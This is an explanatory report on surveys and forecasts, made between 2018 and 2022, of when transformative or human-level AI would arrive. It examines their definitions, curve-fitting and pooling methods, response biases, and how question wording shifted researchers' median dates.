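# Forecasts of Transformative AI Before ChatGPT: What Researchers, Funders and Forecasters Expected, 2018 to 2022

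## What was being forecast and how a median date is calculated

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) identified 19 surveys on a related question, when machines would match people at their work. The earliest was from 1972. The answers became more important once charitable funders began to ask how much they should spend on addressing the risks of advanced AI. A funder who expects such AI in fifteen years will back different people and projects from one who expects it in sixty.

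The years from 2018 to 2022 were the last in which people made these forecasts without having seen ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and that had 100 million users within two months. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. A journal published the results in 2018, and later survey teams reused the questions. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* describes the wording as almost identical each time, so the rounds can be compared with one another. They are harder to compare with other forecasts from these years, which often gave dates for different things.

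### The events

The term TAI comes from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work in this period. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a loose definition, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and a more detailed one that any of three developments would satisfy:

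- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be in most respects a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), since it would include a system that sped up science enormously but was useless at everything else.

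Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the change, taking it to mean the much smaller "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, a paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, notes that some writers did use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. That means growth of 20% to 30% a year, compared with 2% to 3% now. The tenfold figure comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Cotra's written definition assumes that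 people use the software wherever it would be profitable. The model built on it estimates a proxy for TAI's arrival, the year when the computation to train such a system becomes affordable.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used a lower threshold, defining transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of paid human tasks at the level of a typical human, without using the term "transformative AI" in the questionnaire. They asked about 90% and 99% twice, once for many narrow systems taken together and once for a single algorithm that could do all of those tasks.

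The AI Impacts surveys used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so an HLMI date is conditional on that assumption. Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because an occupation consists of tasks, HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive close together, but respondents have put them more than sixty years apart.

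Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about an easier milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", which confusingly has the same abbreviation, HLMI. It is reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. They took the tasks from O\*NET, a database of the tasks that current occupations require.

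AGI has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to pursuing goals independently. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, have to write criteria that somebody can check, so their questions describe a narrower milestone that is easier to reach. Karnofsky's 2021 essay series, *Forecasting transformative AI*, used a different milestone called "PASTA", meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance.

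In rough order from least to most demanding, with TAI at the end because it belongs on another scale, the main events are these:

| Event | What has to be true | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of paid tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | AI systems between them can do half of paid human tasks | A typical human |
| AGI on a forecasting platform | A system meets the platform's written criteria | Differs by platform |
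| 90% of tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Machines collectively can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid worker of 2019 |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| FAOL | Machines could carry out every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| TAI (Cotra) | Software would multiply world economic growth by ten if used wherever profitable | Growth of 2% to 3% a year |

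HLMI means that machines can do every task better than people, which includes doing 90% of tasks better than the median worker. A consistent forecaster must therefore date the 90% event no later than HLMI. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues newly contacted in 2019 gave the 90% event an even chance of happening by 2060. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI an even chance by the same year, so they expected considerably more from machines by 2060 than the 2019 group did.

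TAI has no fixed place in the order. Cotra thought a system could be transformative even if it was somewhat less capable overall than a human, so TAI could come before HLMI. But someone who doubts that the world economy can grow by 20% a year, whatever machines can do, might expect HLMI in 2050 and no TAI at all. According to Cotra, most economists consider even 6% annual growth implausible this century.

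Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then it spreads into widely used products, and finally it affects productivity, labour markets or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains appeared two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, so the lag may be much shorter for AI. HLMI and FAOL dates refer to the first stage, so an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 does not contradict a computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030.

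### One person's curve

A full forecast gives F(t), the probability that the event will have happened within t years, for every value of t. Plotted against time, F(t) is a cumulative curve that starts near zero and never falls. The year in which it reaches 50% is the median date, and the number of years until then is the horizon. The gap between the 10% date and the 90% date measures the forecaster's own uncertainty, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the logarithm of that gap. A forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2030, 2060 and 2150 has the same median as one whose dates are 2055, 2060 and 2065, but only the first has reason to prepare for 2030.

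Disagreement is the spread of median dates between people, which is separate from how unsure each person is. Ten researchers could all be very unsure and still give the same median date of 2060, or each could be nearly certain of a different decade.

Survey teams cannot ask for a whole probability curve, so they ask for three points on it. Fixed-probabilities questions ask how many years the respondent thinks it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Fixed-years questions ask for the probability within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one of the two forms. Fixed-years questions produce later dates, although logically the choice of form should make no difference.

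To get from three points to a curve, both Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, whose density at time t is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The scale θ stretches or squeezes the time axis. The shape k governs how the danger (or hope) of arrival changes: with k = 1 the chance that the event comes in the next year, if it has not come yet, stays the same for ever, and with k above 1 that chance starts low and rises. A computer tries values of k and θ until it finds the pair that makes the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities as small as possible in total.

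A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers from 2023 and found that the worst fits matched two points closely and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. By Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When Adamczewski instead used curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, so this flaw matters more for interpreting individual forecasts than group forecasts.

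The gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the event will never happen. Zhang and colleagues warn that this probably makes the far end of their combined curve too steep. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of 164 people gave at least one answer beyond 5,000 years, which the survey team interpreted as "never".

### Combining people

Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, which statisticians call a mixture. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the fitted shape parameters and the median of the fitted scale parameters, and drew a gamma curve with those two numbers. They cited evidence that this median-parameters method forecasts more accurately and is less sensitive to outliers. The simplest method is the median of medians, which takes the middle one of everyone's 50% dates. It needs no fitted curve,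 and it gives a single year with no spread around it.

A small example shows how far apart these can land. Suppose that three people each think the event equally likely to arrive in any coming year if it has not arrived before, and that their medians are 10, 40 and 160 years. Their waiting times are then exponential, the gamma distribution with k = 1, and for a median of m years the curve is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). The years until each probability are:

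| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early forecaster | 1.5 | 10.0 | 33.2 |
| Middle forecaster | 6.1 | 40.0 | 132.9 |
| Late forecaster | 24.3 | 160.0 | 531.5 |
| Mixture | 3.6 | 34.6 | 283.6 |
| Median-parameters | 6.1 | 40.0 | 132.9 |

All three forecasters' curves have the same shape, so the median-parameters curve is the one with the middle scale. The median of medians is also 40 years. With real answers, the median shape and the median scale may come from different people, and the resulting curve may not match any one person's forecast.

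The mixture is much wider than any individual forecast. Its 90% date is 78 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with about 22 times for each individual. The mixture reaches 10% after 3.6 years, when the early forecaster's probability is 22%, the middle one's is 6% and the late one's is under 2%, so about three quarters of the group's probability at that point comes from one person. It reaches 90% after 283.6 years, when the early and middle forecasters are almost certain that the event has happened but the late one is only at 71%. That person's doubt makes up nearly all of the remaining 10%. Readers who see only the combined curve can't tell whether it is wide because the forecasters disagree or because each of them is uncertain.

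The mixture's median also moves, to below 40 years, because the three probabilities at 40 years are 94%, 50% and 16%, which average 53%. If the late forecaster's median had been 1,600 years instead of 160, the mixture's median would be about 44 years and its 90% date about 2,780 years, but the median-parameters curve would not have changed. Whether that stability is desirable depends on whether the late forecaster has real information. A mixture suits a reader who thinks any of the three might be right and can't tell which, while a median suits one who suspects that extreme answers are mostly noise. Adamczewski used the median probability at each year, but expressed very low confidence that this was an improvement.

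In the surveys, the choice of method has affected the middle of the curve less than its ends. With the 2016 answers, the mixture reaches a 50% chance of HLMI in 2061, and the curve with median parameters reaches it in 2058. With the 2019 answers, the two methods reached 50% in nearly the same year, but the median-parameters curve was steeper. Averaging the dates themselves can give a much later result, because a few very distant dates raise the mean. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single algorithm could do 99% of paid tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years and the mean was 106.

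Published charts usually draw a band around the combined curve. The survey teams recompute the curve thousands of times from random resamples of their respondents and shade the range containing 95% of the results. The band therefore shows how precisely they have measured the group's average, not how much respondents disagree. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to converging views. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

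### Horizons and dates

Somebody who said "forty years" in both 2018 and 2022 moved their predicted date from 2058 to 2062. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" of this kind in older predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever people made them. The finding rests on a small set of cases.

This pattern need not be a failure to learn. After four years with no arrival and no other news, the middle forecaster in the example should again expect a median wait of 40 years. More generally, anyone who thought the event might happen in the years that have now passed has to spread that probability over the years still to come, and this alone moves the median date later. A median date that stays the same therefore suggests that something else has offset this shift. The mixture date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, while a constant horizon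 of 45 years would have moved it to 2067.

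## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2016 to 2022

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by 2040, machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey from early 2017 about the same event. The median forecasts were 2061 among authors at AI conferences, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among readers of a news website.

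The experts' dates in these two baseline surveys are more than twenty years apart, at least partly because different kinds of expert answered. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small field whose members think researchers should pursue general intelligence directly. This group had the highest response rate, 65%, compared with 29% for the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of their four groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. The median date was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Walsh had expected researchers outside the AGI field to be more cautious. The 2017 results fit that expectation, although the two surveys were also four years apart and used different answer formats.

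### Four surveys and their dates

Most later work builds on a survey that Grace and colleagues ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes and offered a financial reward, and the invitation did not mention its subject. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only 259 answered the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Averaging their probability curves gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

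AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a web page, lists plain medians instead of a mixture. Respondents who answered in years gave medians of 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. Their median date for a 10% chance was therefore six years later than the mixture's date of 2025. Respondents who answered in probabilities were more sceptical, giving a median chance of 1% for HLMI within ten years. The mixture's earlier date thus came from a minority who thought HLMI might be very close.

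Another weakness of the 50% date is that it relies partly on extrapolation. The survey team meant to ask half of the respondents for the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 50 years, but a typing error turned the 50 into 40. Later rounds repeated the error to keep the results comparable, and it is still in the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used. In 2016 the median answer for 40 years was 30%, so most people in that half of the sample never gave a date by which they thought HLMI more likely than not. Their 50% dates were extrapolated from the fitted gamma distribution.

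In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited respondents by approaching randomly chosen people at ICML and IJCAI, two large AI conferences held back to back in Stockholm, and at a smaller gathering on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the survey. The 40% completion rate was about twice the 2016 survey's response rate, but it doesn't count people who declined when approached.

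In the survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for, and expected this to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts for AI systems that could together do 90% of tasks were a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. For 99% of tasks, the corresponding times were 25, 50 and 99 years. Requiring one algorithm to do the whole 90% added seven and a half years to the median. People at the human-level AI gathering gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two larger conferences. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), the journal version, leads with the early end of the range, a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at 90% of their tasks within the decade.

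In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran another survey of ICML and NeurIPS researchers, contacting all 2,652 people who had published at the conferences in 2018. Of these, 524 (20%) responded. A technical error had removed questions from some copies of the survey, so the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020. Of the respondents, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions and 14 gave unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell over time. That left 296 people, 289 of whom gave a forecast for human-level machine intelligence. The 50% date of 2060 therefore comes from about 11% of the researchers contacted.

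This is 17 years later than the 2043 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey found for a very similar event. Several differences could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues required machines to beat the median paid worker, while the 2018 survey required them only to match a typical human. Everyone in the 2018 survey answered in years, the form that produces earlier dates, but only half of Zhang and colleagues' respondents did. The 2018 respondents had also just estimated that AI would be able to do 60% of tasks within a decade, which may have made them reluctant to put 90% forty years away. Neither survey tested these explanations.

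AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, finishing about four months before ChatGPT came out. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that about 4,271 randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 were invited. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, and 461 answered the HLMI question. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2059. While preparing the next round, Grace and colleagues made small changes to the code and data cleaning that moved the 50% date to 2060, the figure later papers use.

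The table converts answers given as a number of years to calendar dates, counting from the year of the survey. A dash means the survey team gave no headline date for that point.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%), four expert groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
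| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%), NIPS and ICML authors | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016, plain medians | The part of the same sample that answered in years | HLMI | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 authors at AI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics experts | The same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
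| Walsh, 2017 | 548 readers of a news website | The same | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 of 406 (40%), attendees at three conferences | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%), 296 analysed, NeurIPS and ICML authors | Over 90% of tasks, better than the median paid worker | – | 2060 | – |
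| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%), NeurIPS and ICML authors | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |

For dates beyond 2100, respondents to Walsh's survey could choose only "after 2100" or "never", so the experts' 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 depend on how the calculation treated those two answers.

Except in the 2018 survey, every group of published researchers surveyed from 2016 onwards gave a combined 50% date between 2060 and 2065, although the events they were forecasting differed greatly. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs, and took the closeness of the two results as a sign that experts outside machine learning hold similar views. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which the supplement to the 2016 survey describes as less demanding and therefore likely to produce earlier dates.

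One explanation is that people who see a single definition pay little attention to its details and answer a vaguer question, such as "when will machines be as good as us?" The 2018 survey offers some support for this, because its respondents saw the 90% and 99% thresholds in the same questionnaire and put them 25 years apart. The groups also differed in specialism, and the survey teams combined the answers in different ways, so the agreement around 2060 may be partly a coincidence. In either case, the agreement is weak evidence that researchers had a settled view about any one of these events.

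### How far the date moved

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the HLMI timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The forecast horizon fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The forecast date moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059, or one year earlier after the recalculation.

The 10% date moved in the opposite direction, from 2025 to 2029. As a group, the 2022 respondents thought HLMI less likely to arrive in the 2020s than the 2016 respondents had, and very slightly more likely to arrive by 2060. Grace and colleagues report that 56% of the 2022 respondents thought progress in their own research area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 18% thought it had been faster in the first half. Faster progress is compatible with an unchanged date if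 the 2016 researchers had already expected progress of about that speed.

The 2019 survey also seemed to show stability, although its respondents were forecasting the easier 90% event. By the method Zhang and colleagues used, the 2016 and 2019 dates were only two years apart, and the two curves did not differ significantly. If the 2019 respondents took the definition seriously, similar dates for an easier event would mean that researchers had become more cautious since 2016. If they paid it little attention, researchers' views had hardly changed. Comparing the surveys cannot show which happened, because different people answered different questions. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

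Zhang and colleagues also had a better test, because they resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Of the 352 they contacted, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of these to their earlier answers. All 49 got the original HLMI definition and the same form of question. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 one. After three more years of progress in AI, they thought HLMI was 57 years away, up from 46.

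The change was not statistically significant when the team compared the combined curves, and individuals' forecasts did not shift significantly on average. The team also tested the two forms of the question separately. Among people who answered in probabilities, the later forecasts differed from the earlier ones with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. Among those who answered in years, the p-value was 0.86. A result of 0.03 in one of two tests is not strong evidence. With 49 people, the comparison could easily miss a real shift of several years, and a few people changing their minds could produce an apparent shift of 14 years.

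The panel shows no sign that researchers who had thought about the question before were bringing their dates forward. Because the panel's answers shifted, fixed individual opinions are also a less likely explanation for the steady date of about 2060. Perhaps established researchers became more cautious while newcomers to a fast-growing field were more optimistic, or perhaps the panel's shift was noise. The 2022 survey team contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to build a larger matched panel, which could settle the question.

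Forecasts of narrower achievements were less stable. The new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when a result would be public rather than merely feasible. For an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* best-seller list, the 50% date moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how soon respondents expected such milestones and how soon they expected human-level AI. This suggests that many respondents did not base their long-range dates on their views about nearer progress, although the test had limited power because each person had dated only three milestones.

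### What such surveys can show

Around 20% of the researchers contacted responded to the surveys. Low response rates are normal in this kind of work. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, and lower for long invitation lists. The results could still be biased if respondents hold different views from non-respondents. In 2016 the survey team looked up a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found only small differences from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The 2019 respondents had somewhat lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) than non-respondents, and more of them worked in universities. These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's HLMI forecast in 2016.

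These comparisons can rule out a large bias from the characteristics the teams measured, but not from opinions about AI, which nobody can look up for researchers who didn't reply. The vague invitations and the payments were meant to address this by attracting people with no special interest in the subject. They seem to have worked, at least in the 2023 round, in which only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts and alarmed critics therefore did not dominate that sample, but the low figure also raises doubts about the quality of the forecasts, because most came from people who had not studied the question in any depth.

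Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists about the field, because people who think AI is a dead end are less likely to make a career of it. A higher response rate would not fix this. Walsh's results offer a partial check, because the lay readers he surveyed expected human-level machines to arrive more than twenty years earlier than the experts did. However, those readers had clicked on an article about a computer beating professional poker players, so they are not a representative sample of the general public.

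AI researchers may not be good at forecasting AI. They build and study these systems, but the date of HLMI also depends on investment, hardware prices and how hard the unsolved problems turn out to be. Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also point out that long-term progress has been regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and in some areas of AI performance, and researchers who know these trends could use them. That argument works best for forecasts of the trends themselves. To forecast HLMI from a trend, a researcher also has to know what level of performance or computing power would be enough, and nobody in these years had measured that.

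Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about the next three years to gauge how well their respondents could forecast. One was whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Such questions can reveal severe overconfidence, but they are a weaker test of whether someone can forecast an event fifty years away, for which no track record exists.

The best argument for taking the combined dates seriously is that the average of many poor guesses is often better than the guesses themselves. Grace and colleagues make this argument, while conceding that their respondents disagree too much for many of them to be close to the truth and that small changes of wording move the answers by decades. But averaging cancels out mistakes only when people make them in different directions, so it doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. Researchers at the same conferences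 read the same papers and saw the same systems succeed and fail. If the systems of 2016 or 2022 gave a misleading impression of future progress, most respondents would have been misled in the same direction, and collecting 738 responses in 2022 rather than the 352 of 2016 would not have reduced that error.

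## How far researchers disagreed and how wording changed their answers

The combined dates near 2060 average over individual answers that range from a few years to never. That range partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but it also depends on which version of a question each person received. Answers differed far more between versions than the headline date changed between 2016 and 2022.

### Very late dates and "never"

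In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the mean forecast was well above the median for all five scenarios. The table gives the years until a 50% chance of each scenario, and the number of respondents whose answers the team read as "never" (more than 5,000 years).

| Scenario | Median | Mean | "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems together do 50% of tasks | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| AI systems together do 90% | 25 | 65 | 6 |
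| One algorithm does 90% | 32.5 | 61 | 8 |
| AI systems together do 99% | 50 | 78 | 15 |
| One algorithm does 99% | 50 | 106 | 15 |

A few very high answers can produce gaps like these between the mean and the median. With about 150 usable answers, one person who says 5,000 years adds 33 years to the mean and barely affects the median. The means also leave out the strongest doubters, because the team could not average answers of "never" and dropped them. Putting all 15 back at the far end would move the middle of the ranking by only seven or eight places, so the median would probably change little, but the mean would no longer be meaningful.

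The people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 are an extreme case. Among the 27 who answered in years, the mean time to a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 453 years to 125, while the median fell only from 47 to 40. The means alone therefore exaggerate how much the typical forecast changed.

Fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers hides some of this doubt, because the curve always approaches 100%. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an even chance that HLMI will never come, and gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 35% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 93 years passes within one percentage point of all three answers. But it reaches 50% after 64 years and 88% after 200, although the respondent's own probability would never exceed 50%.

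People who answer in years can write "never". For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100 million years before fitting the curves, and found that the exact figure made no difference to the results. This is probably because of how the curves are fitted. If someone answers 30 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, a gamma curve that matches the first two answers passes 99% within 500 years. At 100 million years, the curve is only ten percentage points above the person's answer of 90%, which the fitting method treats as a small error. The combined forecast then doesn't reflect this person's doubt. It does reflect the doubt of people who also answer "never" for 50%, because their curves stay below 50% for millions of years.

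The combined curves therefore make researchers look surer than they were that HLMI would arrive eventually. The distortion is smaller for dates up to about 2060, because respondents' own answers constrain the curves there.

Some extreme answers may reflect carelessness with probabilities rather than conviction. Of 157 experts in the 2018 survey, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% on at least one of its four short-term questions.

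### Tasks and occupations

HLMI concerns tasks and full automation of labor (FAOL) concerns occupations, but the two should arrive close together. Yet the combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within 122 years. In 2022, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues gave everyone a random selection of the questions, so the two groups of respondents were not different kinds of people. The groups were fairly small (259 and 97 people in 2016, 461 and 202 in 2022), but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixty years that appeared again in 2023. A few extreme answers do not explain it either, since the median answer for FAOL in 2016 was 100 years, compared with 40 for HLMI among people who answered in years.

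In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. People who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski lists, people who answered in probabilities gave on average a 55% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 25% chance of FAOL within 50. If the two events coincide and the instruction is the only difference, these figures roughly imply that respondents on average thought a major disruption more likely than not. The surveys did not ask about this, so the explanation remains possible, but it would mean that respondents were very pessimistic about the next half-century.

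Another possibility is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, which might take longer to automate. Other survey answers count against this. In 2016, researchers' combined forecasts for when particular occupations would be automated were calculated separately for those educated in Asia, Europe and North America. Across the three groups, the forecasts ranged from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 10 to 20 for retail salespeople, 31 to 46 for surgeons, and 80 to 124 for AI researchers, who do little physical work. In 2023, the survey also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77.

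The dates for AI researchers also show that the gap does not come only from the word "all", which could have made people wait for some obscure last job. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, yet even the earliest regional date for automating that occupation was 35 years later than the combined date for HLMI. Perhaps respondents found it easier to imagine machines doing "every task" in the abstract than doing the job they knew best. This would fit a third suggestion from Grace and colleagues, that thinking about particular occupations changes what people expect. Everyone who answered the FAOL question had just estimated when four occupations would be automated.

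A fourth suggestion is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, although the instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Researchers cannot test this with the existing data. They also cannot separate the effect of the disruption instruction from that of the preceding questions, because the two always changed together. To separate them, a survey team would need to run an experiment that varied each independently.

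Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues extended this progress at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years to human level. That is close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for FAOL. It supports the earlier date only modestly, because one research area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

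The choice between the two questions affects the trend as well as the date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164. The FAOL shift may be noise, because so few people answered that question. Taken alone, it would suggest that researchers were becoming more sceptical, but hardly anyone reported this because HLMI received most of the attention. Adamczewski later found that HLMI figures had been reported far more widely than FAOL figures. When AI Impacts first published the 2022 results, it had not yet analysed the FAOL answers, so it warned that the HLMI date was probably too early as an overall estimate from the survey.

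### Answering in years or in probabilities

People who answer in years (the fixed-probabilities form) give earlier dates than people who answer in probabilities (the fixed-years form). Zhang and colleagues' regression on the 2019 answers implies that the fixed-probabilities form made a person's 50% horizon 43% shorter, and the standard error gives a range from about 17% to 61% shorter. They mistakenly describe the horizons as 57% shorter. Their coefficient of −0.570 is a change in the logarithm of the horizon, and e^(−0.570) is 0.57, so the horizons were 57% as long.

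Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their regression to add that none of its significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested. The effect of question form has better support than that caveat suggests, because survey teams assigned the two forms at random and found a difference in the same direction each time. In 2016, one form gave an estimate about 29% shorter than the other. In 2023, the combined horizon for HLMI was 17 years with one form and 34 with the other.

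Adamczewski gives an example from the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, in which two groups read the same description of the job. Among people who answered in probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50%. Among those who answered in years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that people asked about the next ten or twenty years can easily enter 0% or 1%, whereas people asked to name the year for a 10% chance may be reluctant to give a very distant one. It is also not known which form is more accurate. The AI Impacts surveys give each form half the weight. Because the two groups of respondents gave quite different answers, a different weighting would have moved the surveys' HLMI date.

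The same split helps explain why the combined HLMI date of the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved 14 years later. The shift came from the 22 who answered in probabilities, whose median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who answered in years, the median horizon became seven years shorter, which moved their date from about 2063 to 2059. Both groups should have moved later if researchers had really become more cautious, which is another reason not to read much into the 14-year shift.

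### Region, conference and seniority

The largest difference between groups in the 2016 survey was regional. Grace and colleagues used the place where respondents took their first degree as a proxy for where they came from. In the combined forecast, HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and within 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The median was 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. After adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, the North American horizons were still nearly three times as long as the Asian ones.

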